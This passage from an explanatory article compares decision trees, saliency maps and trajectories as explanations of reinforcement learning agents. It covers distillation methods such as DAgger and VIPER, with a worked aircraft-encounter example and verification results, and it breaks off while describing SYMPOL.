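# Comparing decision trees, saliency maps and trajectories as explanations of reinforcement learning agents

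## Reinforcement learning agents and what an explanation of one must do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Without being shown the right move, it tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) list game playing, robot control and the fine-tuning of chatbots among its recent successes. Most of these systems store what the agent has learned in a neural network, a function that can have millions of adjustable numbers, or billions in a chatbot. A person reading those numbers would learn almost nothing about what the agent will do.

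The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to close this gap. Its methods include decision trees, which restate an agent's behaviour as a chain of yes-or-no tests; saliency maps, which score how strongly each part of the input affected a decision; and trajectories, which show what the agent does over a stretch of time.

### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state.

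"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore include any information from the past that affects what happens next. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of the Atari game Pacman. One screen image does not show which way anything is moving, so designers stack the last four processed images and treat the stack as one state. Any explanation of such an agent has to account for all four images, which is easy to forget when looking at a single highlighted picture.

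The rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy. A policy may name one action or give each action a probability. A sequence of states and actions from one run is a trajectory, and a run that reaches an end state, such as the end of a game, is an episode. The return is the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

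With γ = 1 this is a plain sum. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

Two further quantities do most of the work. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows its policy after that. The difference between them, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action: how much better it is than what the policy would get on average. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best possible policy needs nothing else, because it can act perfectly by taking the action with the largest one. Those Q-values also satisfy an equation, named after Richard Bellman, that links each step to the next:

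Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the next state. This is what allows an agent to learn from single steps instead of waiting for the end of an episode.

### An invented encounter between two aircraft

A small invented example puts numbers on these terms. One aircraft, the ownship, follows the agent's advice. Another, the intruder, flies level and may come too close. The state consists of two numbers: h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship in feet, and τ, the seconds until the aircraft meet horizontally. The agent can hold, climb or descend, and it climbs or descends at 25 feet per second. Let m be the vertical distance between the two aircraft when they meet, supposing that the ownship keeps to the chosen action until then. The Q-value of the action is

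Q = min(m, 500) / 500, minus 0.1 for climbing or descending.

The agent therefore receives the full score for 500 feet of separation, nothing extra for more, and a small penalty for manoeuvring. It takes the action with the largest Q-value. If actions tie, it chooses hold first, then the direction away from the intruder (descend when h = 0).

| State | h (feet) | τ (seconds) | Q(hold) | Q(climb) | Q(descend) | Action |
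|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | descend |
| B | 600 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | hold |
| C | 600 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | hold |

In state A, the intruder is 100 feet above the ownship and 20 seconds away. Holding altitude keeps the separation at 100 feet and scores 0.2. Climbing 500 feet takes the ownship through the intruder's altitude to 400 feet above it, which scores 0.7 after a 0.1 penalty. Descending 500 feet increases the separation to 600 feet, which counts as 500, and scores 0.9 after the same penalty. States A and B differ only in altitude, and states B and C only in time.

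A true Q-value is calculated as if the agent returns to its policy after the first action. The formula in this example has the agent continue that action throughout, which makes every number easy to check by hand. Real avoidance systems use more inputs and issue a wider range of advisories, and this example should not be used in flight, for a reason explained below.

### How DQN and PPO produce a policy

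In the encounter, a one-line formula supplies the Q-values. Nobody can write such a formula for a video game, and there are too many possible screens for a table, so a network has to estimate the values. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) does this with a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes four stacked greyscale images and estimates a Q-value for each legal action. Training moves each estimate towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the network's discounted estimate of the value of the best next action. Because consecutive screens are very similar, the algorithm stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. During training, the agent also takes some actions at random so that it tries moves it currently rates low. The finished policy takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value. The method beat all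 earlier approaches on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use a network that outputs a probability for each action or, for continuous controls such as a robot's joints, the centre of a bell curve from which the agent draws its action. A learned value function helps to estimate each action's advantage. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A large update can ruin a policy, so PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range, 0.8 to 1.2 in the setting that worked best. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with this range averaged 0.82.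 The same objective without the limit averaged −0.39.

Both methods are still standard. Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches them among the main algorithm families, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO as background to its own proposal.

A DQN outputs a Q-value for every action, so its estimates of the chosen action and the alternatives can be compared directly. PPO outputs action probabilities and a single value for the state. Explanation methods that need a value for each action are therefore easier to apply to a DQN. One example is VIPER, which copies a network into a decision tree.

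Q-values can also mislead because, as Huber points out, they combine how good the situation is with how good the action is. In state C all three values are 0.9 or more, because the aircraft are already well apart and the choice hardly matters. Someone who asks why "hold" scores 1.0 there may be told why the state is safe rather than why the agent held.

### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

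Much of explainable AI was developed for classifiers, programs that assign inputs to labelled categories, such as pictures to "cat" or "dog". One can treat an agent as a classifier by taking the state as the input and the action as the label. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that many explanation methods for agents extend older ones in this way. This is reasonable for a single decision, but it leaves out much of what makes an agent's behaviour hard to follow.

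The reward for an action can arrive long after the action itself. Mnih and colleagues observe that in an Atari game, feedback on an action may arrive thousands of time steps later. A chess program receives the result only when the game ends, and must then work out which moves deserved the credit. The same delay makes an agent harder for people to understand. Huber describes a warehouse robot crossing an empty stretch of floor, which makes sense only to someone who knows the robot is heading for a free shelf. In state A, the descent carries an immediate penalty of 0.1 and brings its benefit 20 seconds later. Highlighting an input can show that the intruder's altitude mattered, but not what the agent stands to gain by descending.

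Reinforcement learning also has no labels that show whether an action was correct. When a classifier calls a dog a cat, the label exposes the mistake, so anyone studying the explanation knows to look for a fault. Huber describes riding in a family car that adjusted its speed to the traffic signs it read and one day slowed down far more than it needed to. The people inside could not tell whether the car had misread a sign, the cruise control had failed, or they had missed a sign that the car had read correctly. Checking the behaviour against the reward would not always settle such a case, because a reward specifies the designer's goals only indirectly, and a policy that is optimal for it can still look wrong to people. Sometimes people learn from an agent's unfamiliar behaviour. AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself, adopted strategies that were rare in human play,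 and human players have since begun to use them.

Plausibility is a poor test of an explanation. One that looks strange may be a bad explanation of a good agent, or a good explanation of an agent that is bad or has found something new. Trusting an explanation because it seems plausible is probably more dangerous than rejecting one because it looks strange. Milani and colleagues warn against natural-language explanations that sound convincing but aren't grounded in how the agent decides, because they raise trust without justification. Huber adds that even an explanation that mirrors the agent's reasoning perfectly is no help if its users cannot understand it.

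The remaining difference, which has the widest consequences, is that an agent's action helps to determine its next state, whereas a classifier's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. Mnih and colleagues give an example from training: while the agent rates moving left as the best action, most of its training data comes from the left-hand side, and if its preference switches to the right, so does the data. Standard machine learning assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. According to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), this feedback from actions to data breaks that assumption.

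An explanation therefore can't be checked on a neutral set of test states, because which states matter depends on who is acting. Suppose someone builds a readable copy of the agent in the encounter, and the copy's only kind of mistake is that it holds in states like A. Ten seconds later, the intruder is still 100 feet above the copy. With the original agent, the intruder would be 350 feet above by then, and the agent would never pass through the copy's state on the way from A. Examples recorded from the original on that run therefore don't show what to do there. Milani and colleagues raise this problem for every policy that learns by imitation, since it has examples only from the states its teacher visited.

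### Three questions and three kinds of answer

Whether an explanation is good depends on what the person asking wants to know. An engineer who must approve an agent, a pilot who has just watched it do something odd and a controller who works alongside it want to know different things. Milani and colleagues ask researchers to state clearly which questions a method can address, so that users do not, for example, mistake a correlation for a cause.

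A decision tree suits the engineer, who wants to know what rule the agent follows. In the encounter, the formula and the tie-breaks reduce to a short rule. The agent holds if the vertical gap is at least 450 feet or if two seconds or fewer remain. Otherwise, it descends if the intruder is level or above, and climbs if the intruder is below. Stating the rule makes a defect easy to see. With two seconds left and the intruder dead ahead at the same altitude, the agent holds, because the 50 feet it could still gain are worth 0.1, which equals the penalty for manoeuvring, and the agent breaks ties by holding. States A, B and C don't show this defect, so finding it takes either a view of the whole policy or a lucky choice of state to examine.

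The pilot wants to know what the agent reacted to just now, which saliency maps are meant to show. In state B the agent holds. Lowering the intruder to 100 feet gives state A, where the agent descends. Cutting the time to two seconds instead gives state C, where it still holds. Judged by these two changes, the choice depended on altitude and not on time. With two inputs, anyone can make such comparisons by hand. The Atari network takes in 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, so a map of scores laid over the image is much easier to read than a list.

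Trajectories show what the agent will do over time, which is what the controller wants to know. Suppose the agent starts in state A and reapplies its rule every second. It descends for fourteen seconds, levels off, and passes 450 feet below the intruder. The Q-value for state A was based on a gap of 600 feet, but the agent never gets there because the rule switches to hold when the gap reaches 450. A patient reader could work this out from the rule in this example, but with a large network and a complicated environment it is far easier to run the agent and watch.

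The matching is loose. One can also answer the pilot's question with a tree, by following the path that the current state takes through it, and people who watch enough trajectories will start to guess the rule, rightly or wrongly. Some questions, such as why training produced this policy and not another, fall outside all three families. Milani and colleagues describe methods for that question, which trace behaviour back to particular training experiences or split the reward into named parts.

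### Local and global, post hoc and by design

Research on explaining agents often uses a distinction from work on classifiers, between local explanations, which account for one decision, and global explanations, which account for the policy as a whole. Saliency maps are local, while decision trees and policy summaries are global. A policy summary is a small set of trajectory clips chosen to show how an agent behaves, though each clip shows only particular moments. Huber regards local and global explanations as complementary because a local one leaves out the wider strategy and a global one leaves out the reasons for each choice.

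The other distinction is between policies that are readable by design and post hoc explanations, which are produced after training for policies that weren't built to be readable. Saliency maps and trajectory clips are normally post hoc. Trees can be either, since some methods train a tree as the policy from the start and others distil one from a finished network by training the tree to reproduce the network's actions.

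If a distilled decision tree replaces the network, the tree is the agent's policy and can be read directly. But if the network still makes the decisions, the tree is only a description of the network, and may be wrong in some states. Milani and colleagues express the same reservation about such surrogate models, because the reader sees an approximation rather than the original policy.

Surveys of the field do not agree beyond these two distinctions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers, finds no consensus on how to classify them, and proposes a new scheme that sorts methods first by what they explain (the policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Milani and colleagues use three classes: the features behind an action, the influence of training and of the decision process, and long-term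 behaviour. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the field by agent model, reward, state and task. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) proposes a taxonomy based on six aspects, which it calls unified, but later surveys did not converge on it.

How decision trees are classified affects what they are compared with. Milani and colleagues put them under feature importance, with saliency maps, because a tree shows which features led to an action. Saulières puts them under the policy, next to policy summaries, because their main product is a readable policy, from which the explanation of any one action follows. Of the 88 works on readable policies in Saulières's survey, 27 use decision trees, 10 of them learned directly and 17 distilled from another policy. Both classifications describe trees correctly, but they lead to different comparisons. Under the first,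 the natural comparison is with a saliency map, on how well each accounts for a single action. Under the second, it is with a handful of clips, on how well each conveys how the agent behaves. A tree could easily explain an action better than a saliency map does and still convey the agent's behavior less well than the clips.

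## Copying a trained network into a decision tree

The rule for the aircraft encounter came from a one-line formula. A trained network has no formula short enough to simplify, so most methods run the network, record the action it takes in each state, and fit a tree to these examples. This is called distillation. Standard software can fit the tree, but choosing which states to record is hard, because a tree can match the network on every recorded example and still behave badly when it chooses the actions.

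### How CART grows a tree

The usual algorithm is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It starts with all the examples in one group and tries every cut of the form "this input is at most that threshold". It keeps the cut that makes the two resulting groups most uniform in their actions, then repeats the process within each group until the groups are uniform or the tree reaches a size limit. Each cut becomes a test in the tree, and each final group becomes a leaf that outputs the most common action among its examples. Such a tree is called axis-aligned because every test compares one input with one threshold.

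The simplest way to measure how uniform a group is would be to count the examples that the most common action gets wrong. But Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* that if the same action is the most common one on both sides of every possible cut, no cut lowers the count and the choice of cut becomes arbitrary. Measures such as entropy avoid this because they also reflect increases in uniformity that leave the most common action unchanged.

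In the run from state A, the agent descends for fourteen seconds, then holds for the last six with the intruder 450 feet above it. One record per second gives 20 training examples, 14 of "descend" and 6 of "hold". A tree without any tests would always descend and get 30% of them wrong. CART finds two tests that each separate the holds from the descents perfectly, τ ≤ 6.5 and h > 437.5. (Common implementations place a threshold midway between neighbouring examples.) The time τ falls and the altitude gap h grows during this run, so the records don't show which of them made the agent level off.

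### Why the network's own runs are not enough

Suppose CART happens to pick the cut on time. The copy agrees with the agent on all 20 examples. In a new encounter, with the intruder level and 10 seconds away, the copy descends for four seconds, levels off because six seconds remain, and passes 100 feet below the intruder. The agent would have kept descending for another four seconds and passed 200 feet below.

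Training a copy only on the teacher's own runs is called behaviour cloning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than its teacher such a copy can perform. If the copy makes a mistake with probability ε in the states its teacher visits, a run lasts T steps, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, then the copy's total reward can fall short of the teacher's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps the copy may spend in unfamiliar states afterwards. For ε = 0.001 and T = 200 the bound is 40, whereas the shortfall would be at most 0.2 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes. This worst-case bound is tight, because in some tasks the shortfall does grow with the square of T.

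More data of the same kind doesn't help much. Ross and colleagues used a person's driving to train a simple controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart. More laps didn't improve the controller, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped well before an obstacle, so a copy that ended up pressed against one stayed there.

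Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a first copy.
2. Run the copy, and record the states it visits together with the action the teacher would have taken in each.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new copy on everything, and return to step 2. At the end, keep the copy that does best in validation.

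*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. Labelling thousands of states in this loop would take a human teacher a long time, but a network can do it quickly, which is one reason the method suits distillation so well.

In the encounter, a single round adds ten new examples from the copy's poor run from 10 seconds out. The agent would descend in the first eight of those states and hold in the last two. One cut can no longer separate all 30 examples, so CART now produces two tests, h > 437.5 and τ ≤ 2.5. Because the agent acts once a second and altitudes in these runs change in steps of 25 feet, the two tests are equivalent to the agent's true thresholds of 450 feet and 2 seconds. The tree still has no branch for intruders below the ownship, and it will get one only from runs that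 start with the intruder below.

On the kart track, DAgger's controller stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. Its guarantee is also better. The extra cost grows as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the run if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. This u is small when the teacher can recover quickly, but it can be as large as T when recovery is impossible, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning.

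The kart controller was a linear formula, but *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues, 2023) ran the same comparison with trees on seven standard control tasks, using a scheme much like DAgger. With this scheme, CART solved five of the tasks within ten levels of tests, compared with four when trained on the teacher's own runs. Oblique trees, which compare a weighted sum of all inputs with a threshold, improved from five tasks to all seven. The teacher's runs are limited because they cover too few situations. In the pendulum task, for example, a good agent swings the pendulum upright within moments and keeps it there, so nearly all its examples come from one small region and none show the states it has learned to avoid.

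### VIPER: weighting the states where a mistake is costly

DAgger treats all disagreements alike. In the encounter, a copy that climbs instead of holding loses 0.1 in state C but 0.9 in state B. A tree of limited size cannot get everything right, so it should use its tests on states like B. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which builds on DAgger by using the teacher's Q-values to find these states.

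The loss for taking action a in state s is

V(s) − Q(s, a),

the return the copy gives up by taking a once and then following the teacher. It is zero when the copy picks the teacher's action. Added up over a run, these losses equal the expected difference in return between copy and teacher, which makes them a better target than a count of disagreements. CART, however, can't minimise this loss directly. VIPER therefore gives each state a single weight, the loss from the worst action available there:

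w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

The agent in the encounter takes the action with the largest Q-value, so V(s) is that value.

| State | V(s) | Lowest Q-value | Weight | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 41% |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 53% |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6% |

VIPER works in rounds. It runs the teacher in the first round and the latest tree in every later one, labels each visited state with the teacher's action, and adds the examples to the dataset, as DAgger does. It then draws a new training set from the dataset, picking each example with a probability proportional to its weight. If the dataset held A, B and C once each, their weights would total 1.7, and about 41% of the draws would be A, 53% B and 6% C. Ordinary CART then grows a tree on the drawn examples. After the last round, VIPER uses cross-validation to choose the best tree from all the rounds.

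For teachers without Q-values, such as those trained with PPO, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives each action. This measures how likely the teacher is to take each action, which may not match how much the choice affects the return.

An artificial example from the paper shows how far counting mistakes can mislead. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a prize of T at the left end and a slightly smaller prize, T − α, at the right end. To collect the left prize, the agent must take a different action once it reaches that end. The teacher walks left and collects T. Suppose each side has nine steps, T is 30 and α is 0.5. A copy that always goes left agrees with the teacher nine times, gets the tenth action wrong, and earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees at every step but earns 29.5. The first copy makes far fewer mistakes,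 but by VIPER's loss it gives up 30, compared with 0.5 for the second.

VIPER gives a state the same weight whichever mistake the tree makes there. In state B, descending reduces the expected return by only 0.1 and climbing reduces it by 0.9, but the weight is 0.9 in both cases. Li and colleagues propose a method that penalizes each action separately, using the teacher's advantage for that action.

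A more troubling limit is that errors in the teacher's values carry over to the weights. In the encounter, the teacher wrongly assigns a Q-value of 0 to all three actions when an intruder is dead ahead at the same altitude with two seconds left. The weight is therefore 0, and VIPER never samples that state, even though it matters most to anyone on board.

### The exact tree for the encounter

Because the encounter has a formula, it is possible to work out the tree that a perfect copying method should arrive at. Take an intruder that is level or above, so h ≥ 0. Descending then gives at least as much separation as climbing, and the only question is whether descending beats holding. A manoeuvre costs 0.1, which is worth 50 feet of separation, so it pays only if it adds more than 50 feet that count. Descending adds 25τ feet, and that is more than 50 only if τ > 2. Separation beyond 500 feet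 earns nothing, so there must also be more than 50 feet left to gain, which means h < 450. For an intruder below, the same argument holds with the signs reversed. The result is the agent's short rule, written as a tree of four tests:

- If τ ≤ 2, hold.
- Otherwise, if h ≥ 450, hold.
- Otherwise, if h ≤ −450, hold.
- Otherwise, if h ≥ 0, descend; if not, climb.

This tree picks the same action as the agent in every state, including ties. No axis-aligned tree can do this with fewer tests, because the agent's behaviour changes at four thresholds and each test covers only one. The agent's defect is in the first test, which returns "hold" before the altitude is checked.

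### How large the trees get, and how fast a computer can check them

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER in 2018 on the Atari game Pong, where the best possible score is 21. The teacher was a DQN that played perfectly from screen images. The trees worked from seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, because tests on single pixels would be hopeless to read. The smallest trees that reached a given score were:

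| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The weighting makes trees that play perfectly roughly ten times smaller. VIPER needs a tree six times as large to score 21 as it does to score 20. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous controls, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its PPO-trained teacher. A tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) was enough to balance a pole on a cart.

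A tree with 9,757 nodes is too large to understand by reading it. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them, and trees have a large advantage over networks there. One property they checked is robustness, which is how far the inputs can all move at once before the action changes. For a tree, this means finding the nearest leaf with a different action by solving a small linear problem for each leaf. The 769-node tree took under 3 seconds per state. For a network playing the same game, Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. These times are from 2018, and tools for networks have changed since.

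They also proved that a 31-node tree never loses in a simplified Pong where a wall replaces the opponent. The proof shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, at which point the same argument applies again. Both the ball's movement and the tree are piecewise linear, so a standard solver can search all of the infinitely many starting positions at once, whereas tests can try only some of them.

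The solver found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it, even though the tree had a perfect average over 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose badly and added one test at the top that picks a safer action there. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. After either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. Repairing a network is rarely this simple, because changing its weights to fix one region can affect all the others.

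### What a proof about the tree shows about the network

The flaw in toy Pong was only in the tree. The network handled that starting position correctly, though Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether it had other flaws. The proof for the repaired tree covers the controller in use only if the tree replaces the network, because the two may act differently in exactly the state that matters.

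A tree can play well without closely matching the network's behaviour. With trees limited to a size of 80, Li and colleagues found that VIPER scored 21 at Pong, but the states it visited were much further from the teacher's than those visited by their own method, which scored about as well. VIPER adds training examples that include states the teacher would never enter, and these also shape the tree. Without the added examples, the tree matched the teacher's behaviour about as closely as VIPER's did, but scored −7.6. Engelhardt and colleagues often obtained trees that scored higher than their teachers. A higher score is welcome if the tree is meant to replace the network, but such a tree evidently behaves differently from the network, so it is an imperfect account of what the network does.

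Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, describe a case in which the tree is meant to replace the network. They trained networks to choose gears for an automatic gearbox. By their account, the rules for car software do not allow a network in the vehicle. There are only three inputs, so they could sample the whole state space on a grid and did not need DAgger. They turned a tree with three levels of tests into a look-up table of 30 entries, the format that engineers in the field already use. At road speeds above about 40 km/h, with the accelerator pressed no more than halfway, the table gave gear 8 for every range of engine speed except the highest, where it gave gear 5. An engineer can see this odd entry and correct it by hand. On the training route, the small tree got 40.9 miles per gallon, compared with 46.5 for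 the network and 38.8 for the existing gear logic. Trees needed about nine levels before they reliably matched their networks.

A proof about the tree also holds for the network if the tree is an exact copy. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for making exact copies of networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which units pass their value on, the network reduces to one linear formula per action. The algorithm builds a tree that first tests whether each unit's input is above zero and then compares the formulas, leaving out branches that no input can reach. The tree and the network choose the same action for every input, so engineers can verify the tree and run the network. Verifying the tree was 21 times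 faster than verifying the network for one simple control task and twice as fast for another. However, every test uses a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the tree is of little use to a person reading it.

### A 2026 study of drones that communicate

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies the approach to several agents at once. In the simulation, teams of three to seven drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, send each other short coded messages, and try to capture three targets. Farooq and Iqbal trained one CART tree per drone on 100,000 examples. In the main experiment, with five drones, each tree had 15 levels and about 1,800 internal nodes. Fidelity, the share of states in which the tree picks the network's action, was 97.9% on examples held back from training. Trees given only the drones' raw observations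 reached 78.2%, and 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, accounted for the difference.

A program then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a tool that calculates the probability of events in a system with random elements. Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties, and 16 met their thresholds, including all five on safety. The probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The drones missed the other two thresholds. They captured all three targets within 200 steps in 43.8% of cases, against a threshold of 50%, and divided up roles less often than required.

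These results hold for a model of the trees. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal model drones in pairs and represent their neighbours by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. They acknowledge this limitation and that little follows for the networks. They show that the probability of a bad event under the network is at most the probability under the tree plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, this bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. A fidelity of 97.9% allows about four disagreements per drone in an episode of 200 steps, and one may be enough to cause a collision.

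The evidence about the networks therefore comes from running them. They collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes, and the safety properties compared were all within 0.6 percentage points of the values for the trees. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred close to another drone, which helps to explain the good match. These simulations are useful evidence but not proof, and they apply to drones that start at random positions, as in training. The trees give auditors something to inspect, but nobody reads all 1,800 tests. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the parts that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

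### Soft trees and trees with formulas in their leaves

If axis-aligned trees grow too large, one can make each node do more. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, use nodes that weigh all the inputs together and choose a branch by probability. At node i, the probability of going right is

pᵢ(x) = σ(x · wᵢ + bᵢ),

where x is the list of inputs, wᵢ a list of learned weights, bᵢ a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Since everything varies smoothly, one can train the whole tree at once by the methods used for networks, instead of one cut at a time.

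For the encounter, a soft tree might begin with a node for "manoeuvre or hold" that computes σ(0.2τ − 0.01h + 1). In state A this is σ(4), or 0.982 in favour of a manoeuvre. A second node, σ(0.05h), gives 0.993 in favour of descending, so the path to "descend" has probability 0.982 × 0.993 = 0.975. In states B and C the first node favours holding. The tree is right in all three states, but its first node is much harder to judge than "τ ≤ 2". The node adds seconds to feet, and a reader needs some algebra to notice that it favours a manoeuvre when two seconds are left and the intruder is level, although the agent holds there.

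Readability also depends on how the tree produces its answer. The explanation is a list of the nodes on one path if the tree uses only the most probable leaf, but it includes every node if the tree averages over all leaves. Frosst and Hinton found averaging slightly more accurate but chose the single path, because the explanation otherwise grows exponentially with depth. In the eight-level tree they tested on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, one path involves 8 × 784 = 6,272 weights, while averaging involves almost 200,000 across all 255 nodes. The tree reached 96.8% accuracy after distillation, compared with 94.5% when trained on the labels alone and 99.2% for the network. People can view each node's weights as a picture when the inputs are images, but not when they are a list of speeds and angles.

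Oblique trees don't use probabilities, but they have the same drawback. Engelhardt and colleagues balance a pole on a cart with a single test, which compares 4.904x − 0.183v + 19.150θ + 1.520ω with a threshold near zero. Here x and v are the cart's position and speed, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and its rate of change. The test replaces a network of 9,155 parameters, but it is still hard to interpret. The size of a weight is an unreliable guide to its importance, so they varied the weights one by one and looked at the effect on the score. The pole's angle mattered most and the cart's speed least.

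Linear model trees use simple tests at the branches and a linear formula in each leaf. In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) copy a DQN's Q-values with one such tree per action. In the pole-balancing task, their trees had about 420 to 660 leaves, while a CART tree with a constant in each leaf had more than 55,000. Their trees also played better than the CART tree, with an average return of about 147 against 101, though the network averaged 176. As with Pong, a closer match to the network did not reliably mean better play. On a task about driving a car up a hill, another method matched the Q-values with less than half the error of Liu and colleagues' trees but earned a lower return, because it had fitted data from the network's poor early play as closely as data from its better later play.

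The reader no longer gets a direct answer. To see why the agent chose one of three actions, the reader must follow three trees to three leaves, calculate three weighted sums and compare them. Copying Q-values can also be harder than copying actions. In the encounter, the value of descending below an intruder is 0.002h + 0.05τ − 0.1 until the separation reaches 500 feet, and 0.9 from then on. The boundary between the two formulas is the sloping line h + 25τ = 500, which axis-aligned tests can only approximate in small steps. The agent's choice of action never depends on that line, and four tests reproduce the choice exactly.

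*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) keeps the formulas but replaces the tree with regions around reference points, each with its own linear controller. Like VIPER, the method uses the teacher's value estimates to determine where the copy needs more detail, and it adds regions where those estimates rate the copy's actions as poor. Other methods, such as SYMPOL, train a tree as the policy from the start, without a teacher.

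## Training decision trees directly and keeping them readable

A distilled tree usually has to be large to perform nearly as well as the network it copies, and large trees are hard to read. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) copied networks into small trees and measured how much performance dropped. On a pendulum task where the best possible score is zero, the network scored −191, trees with five levels of tests scored −1,251, and trees with eight levels scored −854, even with 388 nodes on average. Tree size also grows quickly with depth. In Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees, going from 15 to 20 levels more than doubled the number of tests per drone, to about 4,200.

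A small tree can be trained as the policy from the start instead of being fitted to copy another policy. This is difficult because DQN and PPO learn by gradient descent, and a tree provides no useful gradients.

### Why trees resist gradient training

Gradient descent computes how the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves them all in the direction that improves it. In the aircraft encounter, a state with three seconds left fails the test "τ ≤ 2". It still fails if the threshold moves from 2 to 2.1, so the slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't move the threshold. If the threshold moves past 3, the action changes all at once. The choice of input is just as abrupt, because a test uses either τ or h, with nothing in between.

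CART doesn't need gradients because it tries every possible split, but it does need examples labelled with the correct action, which an agent learning by trial and error doesn't have. It also chooses its splits one at a time, and Marton (2026) notes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that choosing the best split at each node often produces a poor tree overall.

### How SYMPOL trains one-input tests

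SYMPOL, the method that Marton and colleagues propose, stores the tree in a "dense" form with many spare parts. Every node has a score and a threshold for every input. When the tree runs, each node uses only the input with the highest score, together with that input's threshold. The result of the test is

round(σ(x − t)),

where x is the value of the chosen input, t is its threshold, and σ is the same squeezing function as in a soft tree. This equals 1 if x is above t and 0 if it is below. At every point in training, the policy is therefore an ordinary tree that tests one input at a time.

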